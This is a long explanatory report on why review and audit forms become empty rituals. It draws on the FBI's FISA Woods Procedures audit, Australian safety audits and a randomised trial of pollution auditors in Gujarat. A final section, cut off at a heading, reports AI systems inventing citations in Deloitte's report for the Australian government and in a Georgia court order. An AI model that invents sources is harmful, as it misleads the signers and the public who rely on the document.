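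The FBI also told its field offices to account for the Woods Files behind more than 7,000 applications made between January 2015 and March 2020. From their replies, the auditors counted at least 183 missing or incomplete files, including the four they already knew about from their sample of 29. This is about 2.6 percent of the total, compared with 14 percent of the sample. If the true rate were 2.6 percent, a random sample of that size would include four or more such files only about six times in a thousand.

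The auditors did not choose their sample at random, so they may have visited offices that kept worse records than most. But the field offices reported on themselves, and DOJ OIG regards 183 as a minimum. The comparison gives some reason to suspect the inventory missed files.

### What the signatures recorded

Auditors could judge the agent's work by comparing the Woods File with the application, but the signature on the form was generally the only evidence that a supervisor had reviewed the file. They found no notes to the agent, for example, and no indication that the supervisor had traced particular statements to their documents, so they could not tell how thorough the reviews had been or whether supervisors had done them at all.

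Supervisors probably did not generally do the full check, since each application had about 14 failures that the check should have caught. But some may have read the file and trusted too much in what they already knew. DOJ OIG points out that agents and supervisors are close to their cases, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. A supervisor who remembers that the target went abroad in March may see no need to look for the ticket.

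The evidence of skipped checks is more direct for renewals. Some agents told the auditors that they verified only the new statements, because they had verified the old ones for the first application. FBI policy required them to verify both. In one case, errors from the original application were repeated in every renewal. The auditors had looked at only two renewal files at that point, and the pandemic prevented the larger review they had planned, so nobody knows how common the practice was.

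Some agents also kept a single file for a whole series of renewals and organised it to suit the latest application, a practice FBI staff called "cannibalizing" the file. When the newest application omitted a statement, they might remove its supporting document, even though earlier applications still contained the statement. This saved work, but it left later reviewers without the evidence for statements the court had already read.

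The FBI and the Justice Department had two further checks that might have revealed these problems. Each year, lawyers in every field office had to review at least one application for accuracy, and Justice Department lawyers reviewed at least one from each of 25 to 30 offices. Both reviews took place after the court had approved the application. The field office learned in advance which application the reviewers would examine, and staff were expected to gather supporting documents, whether or not they were already in the Woods File. The reviews therefore tested whether the office could find support for a statement afterward, which is an easier test than whether anyone had found it before the application went to court.

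Even so, reviewers regularly found errors. Horowitz describes 34 of their reports, covering 42 applications at the eight field offices. The reports listed about 390 issues, some of them only typing errors, in 39 of those applications. None of the reports identified an issue as material. But Justice Department lawyers were supposed to decide what was material, and the department had not formally received the FBI's own reviews, which found about 250 of the issues.

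FBI headquarters tracked the field offices' reports only to confirm that the offices had done the required reviews, and did not use the results to assess whether the Woods Procedures were effective. The department's lawyers wrote reports on trends in the errors, but these came out between 11 months and two years after the period they covered and did not explain why the errors kept happening. The reviews had thus become another filing requirement, although the FBI already held much of the evidence that its procedures were failing.

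The inventory of Woods Files shows how a count of records can hide their condition. By November 2020, the FBI had told the court that it had accounted for all of its approximately 7,146 files, but it did not mention how many its field offices had needed to repair. An FBI official told the auditors that an incomplete file counted as "accounted for" if an office rebuilt it before an internal deadline. A rebuilt file can help someone check an old application, but it is not evidence that anyone checked the application before the court approved the surveillance. The safety cards that Australian construction workers wrote after an incident were also records made too late to show an earlier check.

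### True statements and missing facts

The Woods Procedures tested whether the statements in an application had support, but not whether the application left something out. An agent could therefore follow every step and still give the court a misleading picture, which is a case of means-ends decoupling.

In the Page applications, the FBI kept relying on Steele's reports after his main source had contradicted them on several critical points in interviews with FBI agents. A statement that Steele had reported something would pass the check, since a document would show that he had. An agent looking for documents to support that statement had no reason to include a record of someone contradicting the report.

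The material omission about the target who wanted to provoke the police is slightly different, because the evidence for the target's remarks also showed the motive behind them. A supervisor who read past the lines confirming the remarks would have had a good chance of noticing that the application left out the motive, even though the form did not require a check for omissions.

The auditors also compared statements with Woods Files without searching the case files for facts that an application should have included. Some of the 209 errors were omissions, but nobody did a full search for them, so the total may leave out some of the most serious faults.

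Finding omissions takes much longer than confirming statements, because a reviewer has to read the whole case and decide what a judge would have wanted to know. The Justice Department began reviewing samples of applications for completeness in May 2020. Its lawyers told the auditors that the reviews were time-consuming but had already proved useful.

### Whether the errors mattered

The government and its inspector general agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how to describe them. In its *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020*, filed that July, the U.S. government told the court that hundreds of pages of facts contained only one material misstatement and one material omission. A fact was material if it was relevant to whether the court would find probable cause. The government reported two more material errors in October. The Justice Department concluded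 that none of the 209 errors had undermined any of the court's findings.

The FBI repeated this conclusion to the press and said that the non-material errors included minor typing mistakes and slightly wrong dates. The head of the department's National Security Division said he was pleased that all the applications had a sufficient basis. DOJ OIG objected that such statements "appeared to display a tolerance for error" and pointed out that 124 of the 201 non-material errors known at the time were neither typing mistakes nor wrong dates.

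Both agencies rejected this criticism, though they accepted the audit's recommendations. The FBI replied that it had analysed materiality because the court ordered it to. The National Security Division said the court's rules required it to distinguish material errors from others, and that the inspector general had taken its statement out of context.

One FBI field office defended the agents' priorities. It worried that staff were diverting effort to "picture perfect Woods binders that literally support every granular fact", whether or not a fact bore on probable cause. This objection is reasonable, because agents have limited time and finding a document for a harmless detail leaves them less of it for the evidence that justifies the surveillance. Because the form required support for every fact, it gave them no guidance on which facts deserved more attention.

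This argument is weak because FBI field offices were not reliable judges of which errors mattered. In 30 cases, field staff initially said that something the auditors had flagged was not an error, but the department's lawyers decided it was. One field office dismissed a concern as "subjective" and not material, but it turned out to be one of the four material errors. Field offices have the main responsibility for reporting inaccuracies, so an error they wrongly dismiss may never reach the lawyers or the court, and there is no opposing lawyer to raise it.

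The two sides largely addressed different questions. The government's analysis is relevant to whether the surveillance was lawful, and its findings on these 29 applications are reassuring if its judgments were sound. Outsiders cannot easily test those judgments, because the applications are secret and the department was assessing its own work. For instance, the department classed the trip to the wrong continent as non-material, which may be right if the rest of the evidence was strong.

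But a low number of material errors does not show that supervisors did the check. Someone who compares a quotation with its source should notice a wrong word even if it doesn't affect the case. Small errors can therefore help show whether anyone did the check, as could the dead citations that the flood charity might plant in its briefings.

### What the audits cannot show

The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment to cover a range of cases, so their results do not give an error rate for the FBI as a whole. The sample had roughly the same proportions of counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases as the larger group, but this does not make it representative in other ways. The pandemic stopped the auditors from adding more applications or discussing every problem with the agents responsible.

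A more serious limit is that nobody compared applications prepared with the form to those prepared without it. The 75 faulty applications of 2000 are a poor baseline because that figure counts applications, not errors, and a search as detailed as the one in 2020 would probably have found more. The errors that remained after 2001 therefore cannot show whether the procedures prevented many others.

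The Woods Procedures probably prevented some errors. An agent who has to find a document for each statement will sometimes discover that the document doesn't support the statement, and correct the draft. Auditors never see those corrections because they read only the final application. The FBI could estimate this benefit by keeping the draft from before the agent compiled the Woods File of supporting documents and counting what changed. Comparing drafts from before and after the supervisor's review would show whether that review added anything.

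### The reforms

After the Page report, the FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions, 12 of which concerned FISA applications. The court appointed an outside adviser, who found these plans insufficient. One resulting change was that field agents, instead of headquarters managers, would swear to the facts in court. In March 2020, the court issued an opinion on how it would enforce the government's special duty of candour in hearings where no one else appears. According to Georgetown Law's *Document Links*, the court acknowledged improvements in the opinion but asked for more.

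The main changes to the Woods Procedures took effect in July 2021:

- The agent on the case normally swears to the application.
- Agents keep Woods Files electronically where possible, with a separate file for each renewal.
- Agents mark every statement in the draft that needs support, for instance by numbering it, and a Justice Department lawyer confirms that they have marked them all.

The FBI and the department also changed their later reviews. The department planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would examine, and its lawyers began to record gaps in the Woods File itself. FBI headquarters began choosing the applications for the field offices' own reviews, which local lawyers could previously choose. A new Office of Internal Auditing would examine the FBI's compliance more broadly.

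Having the agent swear to the application puts someone with closer knowledge of the facts under oath. An agent who must answer personally to a judge also has more to lose from a careless file than a manager who can say he relied on the field office. Numbering the statements should also help reviewers find unsupported ones.

The supervisor's review changed much less. The FBI said it had added several critical steps, including a requirement to review each statement alongside its supporting document. DOJ OIG read the new policy and found that these steps were on the form the supervisor signed. Since at least May 2011, that form had required a signature confirming that the file supported every statement. DOJ OIG saw no significant change in how supervisors conducted or documented the review. It closed five of its ten recommendations at once but left the one on supervisors' reviews open until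 the FBI could provide better evidence of a review than a signature. It also wanted the FBI to consider having someone independent of the case verify the file, and the FBI said it was evaluating options.

### The later record

Most figures published since then concern the FBI's searches of communications collected under Section 702 of FISA. That section lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FBI can search them for information about Americans. The figures measure how well the FBI has followed the rules for these searches, which officials call queries, but not whether a Woods File supports an application.

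Compliance with the query rules appears to have improved. HSToday reported that the Office of Internal Auditing's first results showed 96 percent compliance after a series of reforms, up from a lower rate before them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) cites a rate of 98.5 percent from the staff of a federal privacy board. The staff also found that the FBI's queries about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. They inferred that the new rules were deterring unnecessary queries, but worried that agents might also be avoiding proper ones.

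Several changes came at about the same time, so one cannot tell from the figures which of them worked. One change, from 2023, was escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly break the query rules through negligence, according to a later DOJ OIG report. Congress added restrictions on queries in April 2024. Queries are also easier to audit than reviews of Woods Files, because a computer can log each search, while a supervisor can sign the Woods Form without leaving a record of what she read.

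The improvement may also be fragile. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the inspector general reported in October 2025 that the Office of Internal Auditing was understaffed and that the FBI was merging it into another division. He could not conclude that the FBI's problems with queries were "entirely in the past". This also matters for the Woods Procedures because the FBI had assigned the same office to evaluate them and consider how to add independent verification.

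An audit of the FBI's recorded queries could have found nearly perfect compliance while missing every search that agents made with a filter. Agents could use filters to narrow their search results to particular people, including Americans, and the FBI did not at first treat this as a separate query. The surveillance court ruled on such filters in March 2026. The government had not published the ruling by October, but IBTimes UK cites press reports that the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires.

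## What ties a form back to real scrutiny

The inspector general's auditors discovered the FBI's errors by comparing its applications with the evidence behind them. An organisation that doubts its own review forms often takes the easier course of auditing only the forms, checking that every file contains one and that the reviewer ticked each box and signed before the document went out. The flood charity's two identical forms would both pass this audit, although only one reviewer opened the briefing.

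### Audits that check the paperwork

Many companies hire auditors to examine their safety management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and training records meant to keep workers safe. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed the changes such audits required, known as corrective actions. Most concerned documents and other administrative matters, and few dealt with physical hazards. For instance, an auditor might have a site update the risk assessment for a machine without anyone inspecting it.

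Corrective actions are an imperfect guide to what auditors notice. An auditor who sees a loose guard rail may have someone fix it on the spot and never write it down. But managers track the written actions afterwards, so where the organisation puts its effort depends largely on them.

Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011), in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, identify several ways safety audits in Australia fail even when nobody commits fraud. Staff produce paperwork because the auditor will want to see it. Managers pursue the audit score for its own sake. People disagree about what the criteria mean, auditors lack skill or independence, and nobody involves the workers, who know best whether the documents match the job. Blewett and O'Keeffe conclude that auditing has become a ritual, and that preparing for it distracts organisations from making work safer. They remark that demand for auditing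 seemed to grow after financial audits failed to warn of famous corporate collapses. Their paper is an argument about how audits go wrong, so it cannot show how many injuries audits prevent.

The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England shows what a paperwork audit can miss. A petrol tank overflowed after its gauge stuck and a separate cut-off switch failed. British safety regulators later found that audits had concentrated on whether a system was in place, without testing how good it was or checking whether staff were using it.

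### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that an organisation can make its forms reflect real scrutiny comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor sends a report in a fixed format to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

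The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports and close a plant that filed no report. But the board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors could not have taken all the required samples for that money.

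Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test another arrangement for two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
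- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks.

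To set the second year's pay, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant p:

dₚ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / sₚ

where sₚ is the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. Dividing by it puts pollutants measured in different units on one scale. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air, then averaged those two results, so an auditor whose readings matched the backchecks exactly would score zero. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000.

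The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges backcheck some of these plants too, without warning the auditors or letting the results affect the auditors' pay. This let the researchers measure how accurately auditors with no reason to expect a check reported water and air pollution.

### What the backchecks revealed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases. The backchecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the backchecks found 19 percent in that range. A reading there shows the plant as compliant without looking suspiciously good.

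Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, although neither had anything to gain by hiding this. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a narrow pass was cheaper than sampling the air properly. These auditors were saving themselves work as well as pleasing their clients, like the accountants who signed for audit tests they thought unnecessary.

The next table gives approximate results for all pollutants, worked out from the trial's regression estimates.

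| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (violations reported as compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors reported roughly a third as many violations as the backchecks found under the old system, and about six-sevenths as many under the new one. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, auditors under the new rules reported 39 percent of plants as just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14 percent there.

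Better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. A firm with several teams could have sent its more careful people to the plants where somebody might check. Even so, the firm could evidently do honest work and chose where to do it.

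Training or reminders about integrity may not be enough to fix a neglected review form. The Gujarat firms already had qualified staff and rules against false reports. They began measuring pollution properly when they earned more for accurate work than for convenient numbers.

### Which changes made the difference

Every plant in the new group received all the changes, so nobody can tell from the trial how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, backchecks or accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they thought some would not work alone.

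Their reasoning explains why an organisation might waste its money by adopting just one of these measures. If the charity gave reviewers more time but never looked at their work, they could spend the time on something else. If it repeated some checks but let authors choose their reviewers, authors would keep choosing reviewers who passed everything. And if it assigned reviewers at random but gave them forty briefings a week, they still would not have time to do the checks.

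The trial offers some weaker evidence about individual parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the comparison is between one year and the next, and something else may have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a backcheck at one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

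Higher pay alone probably would not have been enough. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. On average, an auditor who cared only about money would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings, unless getting caught would cost them money.

### What happened to the pollution

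Truthful reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The estimated change in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were real, because those plants had poor records and their other samples were also bad.

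The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst ones, probably because of how the board enforced the limit. When its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. Accurate audits made this threat more credible for the dirtiest plants, but gave plants slightly over the limit little new reason to worry.

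For the flood charity, this means a reviewer has to be able to stop a briefing from being sent. If the director sends every draft on schedule whatever the reviewer writes, filling in the form honestly will only give the council better evidence for its complaint.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive, because the estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and include only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

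The Gujarat auditors were outside contractors with a commercial reason to please the plant, whereas most document reviewers are on a salary and more likely to want to avoid annoying a colleague. But an author who picks her own reviewer creates a similar conflict of interest. Documents are easier to re-check than factories in one respect, because an honest auditor and an honest backchecker can get different readings when emissions change from day to day, but the figure in the engineering study will still be 1,400 homes next month.

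### When firms keep promises to police themselves

In most organisations, nobody independent repeats a fifth of the checks. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes organisations keep their promises under more ordinary supervision. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

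Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep theirs.

Close inspection helped but explicit threats did not. One explanation is that a company that signs up under threat wants the threat to end, and signing is enough to end it. This resembles Laufer's account of companies that buy compliance programmes as a kind of insurance. A company that volunteers is more likely to have managers who believe in the promise, and regular inspections help them defend the expense to colleagues who do not.

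The facilities were not randomly assigned to volunteer or face threats, so the volunteers may already have been better run. The Gujarat trial shows that willingness is not essential, because the plants there had no choice about the new rules. The two studies are compatible if a form can work either because people believe in it or because somebody regularly checks what they wrote. Forms that depend on belief are likely to be least effective in the departments an organisation is most worried about.

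### When a ritual becomes real

An organization can also come to take a procedure seriously because its staff changes. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-Communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a formal budgeting procedure, but its officials did not use it to make the real decisions. Keeping up the procedure required hiring people who understood it, and these newcomers tended to believe in it. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to follow the procedure in practice.

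This is an argument against abolishing every neglected form at once, because an empty form can keep a procedure in place until people arrive who want to do the check. But this happened in a single agency and depended on its recruiting people who thought the procedure was worthwhile. Among the Australian construction workers who filled in safety cards, even new recruits would mostly have learned from mentors who did not believe in the cards.

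Recoupling can also be painful. *The Myth Incarnate* (Tim Hallett, 2010) reports on two years of observation at an American elementary school. The school had long endorsed accountability in principle, while its teachers ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. A new principal then began to enforce the official standards and supervise classroom work closely. The teachers lost their sense of what their work meant and what anyone expected of them, which Hallett calls "epistemic distress". They then came into conflict with the principal.

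Part of the trouble was that the old arrangement had helped teachers by giving them settled routines and letting them rely on their own judgment. Similarly, a charity that suddenly enforces a long-neglected form may end the telephone calls in which reviewers and authors used to sort out doubtful paragraphs. We cannot tell from one school and one principal whether enforcement itself caused the turmoil or whether a more tactful principal could have avoided it.

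In Gujarat, more auditors applied to work under the new rules than the trial needed, probably because the trial offered better terms. The teachers were supervised more closely without being offered better terms. This contrast suggests that an organisation would meet less resistance to enforcing a form if it first gave people time to complete it honestly and asked them which boxes are useless.

### Entries that only the check can produce

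Writing down the source page for each figure, unlike ticking a box, makes the reviewer open the engineering study. She could also record a detail from the study that the draft omits, such as the year an estimate applies to. The FBI's inspector general wanted this kind of evidence rather than just a supervisor's signature.

Another person also has to be able to test the entry. Gujarat's auditors had always submitted detailed numbers, but they could safely make them up as long as nobody repeated the measurements.

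Detailed entries matter even more in document review, because most drafts are mostly right. An invented pollution reading will usually differ from the true one, so a backcheck has a good chance of exposing it. But if a reviewer ticks "figures compared with source" without looking, and the figures happen to be correct, repeating the comparison won't reveal that the reviewer skipped it.

Suppose a reviewer fakes ten forms in a year, the charity re-checks each form with a probability of 20 percent, and one draft in ten contains an error. These are invented numbers. If the form has only ticks, a re-check exposes a fake only when the draft is also wrong, so the chance per form is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probability that she gets through the year without exposure is

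(1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If instead a re-check always exposes a fake, because she had to record details that she could not guess, the probability is

(1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The charity does the same number of re-checks in both cases, but its chance of catching her rises from about 18 percent to 89 percent.

These entries take time to write, and some ways of saving the reviewer time make them less reliable as evidence of scrutiny. If authors attach the source page for each figure, the reviewer can work faster, but she can also copy the page number without reading anything. The charity would then need to ask for a different detail. The entries also suit facts better than judgments. A page number can't show that a reviewer thought hard about whether a barrier was the right answer to the flooding, and a form full of boxes for figures may draw her attention away from that question.

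### Someone independent to repeat a sample

The colleges that did the backchecks in Gujarat could never be hired to audit the same plants. Random selection also protected the backchecks, because neither the plant nor the auditor knew which readings the colleges would repeat. FBI field offices, by contrast, knew in advance which application the reviewers would examine.

In a similar arrangement at the charity, someone outside the project team would choose which briefings to recheck after the reviewers have signed, and would go back to the sources before looking at what the reviewers wrote. If a full check takes three hours and the charity repeats one in five, rechecking adds an average of 36 minutes to each briefing. The earlier spot-check calculation required far fewer inspections, but it assumed that a manager could always recognise a false tick, which is hard when the form has only ticks.

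A re-check can cover only the forms people hand in. About three in ten of the Gujarat plants filed no audit each year, and the new rules did not clearly change that. Some evidence also suggested that especially dirty plants avoided the audit under the old system. The charity would therefore need to compare its lists of published briefings and forms, a task well suited to a paperwork audit.

Checkers can also lose their independence over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the backcheckers might begin to collude with the auditors. In a small office this can happen without a bribe, because two people who re-check each other's work every month soon have a reason to be lenient. Rotating the job helps, though each new person has to learn the subject.

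### Consequences for false ticks

Gujarat had long threatened to revoke dishonest auditors' licences, with little apparent effect. The trial introduced milder consequences. An auditor in the least accurate quarter earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than one in the most accurate half. The researchers announced no consequences during the first year, although auditors may have expected to lose their place in the scheme for inaccurate work. Reports from plants under the new rules showed higher pollution from the start. This suggests that a modest consequence people expect to face can influence them more than a severe one they don't expect.

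An organisation should penalise reviewers for recording checks they did not make, rather than for missing errors. Misreading a figure while comparing it with its source is an honest mistake, but recording a comparison that never happened misleads everyone who relies on the form, even if the figure was right. Treating both alike would give careful reviewers a reason to fear re-checks, and it would not give careless ones a reason to change.

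The form also has to let people admit that they did not do the work, an option American army commanders lacked when they fell behind on training. The charity could add a "not checked" box with space for the reason. Managers would then sometimes have to delay a briefing, or send it out with a note that nobody verified the figures. If they scold the first reviewer who ticks the box, reviewers are unlikely to tick it again.

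Even fair consequences can hurt reviewers' pride. Random selection makes re-checks easier to accept, provided that it includes senior staff.

### Enough time for the work

Gujarat's old limit of 15 plants per team kept caseloads down, but it did not help when the fee was too low to pay for sampling. For a salaried reviewer, the equivalent of the fee is the time she has for checking. A charity that gives her more briefings than she can check in that time has decided to leave some unchecked, even if she signs every form.

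The charity can hire more reviewers, publish fewer briefings, or reserve the full check for briefings in which an error would do serious harm. The last option is the cheapest, and it is acceptable if the charity says openly that the other briefings got only a quick read. It becomes false attestation only when every briefing carries the same form. Choosing which briefings get the full check takes judgment, though, and the FBI's field offices were sometimes wrong about which errors mattered.

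### When enforcement succeeds and the form is wrong

These measures make people follow a form, so they also make its faults do more harm. When a bad form isn't enforced, an experienced reviewer can tick its boxes quickly and spend the afternoon on what worries her. Once her standing depends on the boxes, she has to spend the afternoon on them instead. Policy-practice decoupling, in which people don't really follow the form, then gives way to means-ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it doesn't serve its purpose.

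The Gujarat audits had a weakness of this kind. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls at full strength on the day and save money the rest of the year. The auditor could then report an accurate reading that didn't reflect the plant's usual pollution. Rewarding auditors for accuracy doesn't prevent this, and Duflo and colleagues thought that plants had, if anything, more reason to try it under the new rules. To guard against the problem, the researchers measured pollution separately at the end rather than treating accurate audits as proof of cleaner factories.

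The charity's original four-box form would work badly under strict enforcement. Reviewers would get perfect scores in every re-check because the re-checker would go through the same four boxes. The figure of 14,000 would still go out to the council, and the reviewer would lose the spare hour she might have used to question it.

Before enforcing a form, an organisation can test it by planting errors in the work under review. If conscientious reviewers follow every step and still miss the errors the organisation most wants to catch, it should revise the form first. It can then repeat the test from time to time and delete any item that never leads to a correction.

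The people who re-check the sample should also read some of the briefings without the form. They would start from the published text and the engineering study, look for anything that would mislead the council, and only then ask whether any box on the form could have caught it.

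## What formal review of AI-drafted documents has caught and missed

AI systems sometimes invent sources in the documents they draft, and people have signed and published such documents after some kind of review. The known cases show how errors got past signers, but they are poor evidence of how often review works.

### What changes for the signer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer at the flood charity takes two days to draft a briefing and a reviewer takes three hours to check it fully. Her briefings then need an hour and a half of checking per day. If she starts using an AI system and produces four briefings a day, they need 12 hours, which is more than one reviewer can do. Each briefing now takes longer to check than to draft, so a manager who wants to save time will try to shorten the check first.

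The reviewer of an AI-drafted document may also have no one to ask about a doubtful figure. She used to be able to call the author, who had usually read the engineering study, but the person who prompted an AI system may know no more about the study than she does.

An AI draft gives a reviewer fewer signs that a claim lacks support. A human author who couldn't find a source would more likely leave a gap or a note. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for AI language models, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model always returns something. The model's wording doesn't reliably show whether its answer has any support.

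Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that organisations can keep human review in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it. Their perspective paper presents no new data, so the evidence has to come from particular cases.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist.

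Deloitte said in a September 2025 letter, which the Department of Finance later released, that it trained its staff to review all AI output against source materials. That rule should have prevented this problem. At the end of the project, the team used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, both of which Deloitte described as publishing work. For the citations, staff gave the tool their full source list, the draft citations and a style guide.

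The errors therefore entered during what looked like tidying up. A reviewer who had already checked the argument would have had little reason to go back to the sources after someone reformatted the footnotes.

Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output, and that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". This is one of the few published signs that a review caught anything in an AI draft. But the letter does not give the number of errors corrected or describe what the reviewers checked the output against. Outsiders can't tell whether they searched for each source and missed a few, or glanced down the reference list for odd formatting.

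The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also looked at the draft. On 1 July, three days before the final report was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults in the footnotes and page layout, and the department has since released that list. Nine concerned broken web links and three concerned page numbers. The official called these "initial" formatting issues and the department had another day to comment, so this may not have been its whole review. Testing links could not have exposed the invented books and articles, because their citations had no links, so someone had to search for the titles.

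A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*. A second set of records from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes the questions the journalist sent on 22 August. The journalist listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also appeared not to exist. A third scholar, Terry Carney, had written an article in the journal cited, but under a different title. The journalist said Deloitte had cited it to support software design principles, although it was an article in which Carney had argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation attributed to a judge that did not appear in her orders. The quotation was in the passage on the court case that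 Deloitte had used AI to shorten.

The department's files contain a later line-by-line check of the references. One table marks 13 of its 45 entries "review required". The checker could not find four of these sources, and a fifth was one of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford. The other eight had problems with dates, names or section numbers. This was much closer to real scrutiny than the list of broken links, but the table has no column for whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. If Deloitte had given the correct title for Carney's article, the checker could have marked the entry accurate even though the report had misused the article.

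Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw an independent review, and the firm sent corrected documents on 26 September. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected version replaced the September one in February 2026. The remaining corrections may have been trivial, but the review evidently missed something, even though it followed public embarrassment and senior staff were in charge.

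### A murder case in Georgia

In September 2025, a trial judge in Clayton County, Georgia, denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison for murder. The judge's order had nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point. Assistant district attorney Deborah Leslie had largely prepared the order, according to Land's (2026) opinion for the state's Supreme Court in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. Leslie admitted that she had used AI software to draft the order and the state's briefs, and that she had not verified the citations.

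American judges often let one side draft an order for them to sign, so at least the lawyer who proposed this one and the judge who adopted it had a duty to check it. A written rule already required lawyers to check their Supreme Court filings carefully "for truthfulness and accuracy", but Leslie's brief to that court also cited cases that did not support its arguments.

Someone edited the order before the judge issued it. Law & Crime reported that the state's proposed order was 37 pages long and the final version 33, and Leslie told the justices that the order "was revised". A person can edit every paragraph of a legal order without looking up a single case, but a manager who saw how much work had gone into the changes would probably conclude that the reviewer had been thorough.

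The Supreme Court's justices raised the false citations at a hearing in March 2026, six months after the order. They then ordered the state to explain the citations. Leslie went back through her filings, identified 12 more bad citations in the trial briefs, and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. The court still found at least one that she had missed. It sanctioned her, cancelled the original order, and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. It also urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing proposed orders, that a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

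That advice addresses a weakness in any review form that applies only to AI drafts. Reviewers can't give AI text special attention if nobody tells them which text it is. The trial judge received the order from a prosecutor, and the Australian department received its report from a consultancy. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code, but it told Deloitte that nobody had disclosed AI as the cause of the errors until the letter to the finance department.

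### Two federal judges who withdrew orders

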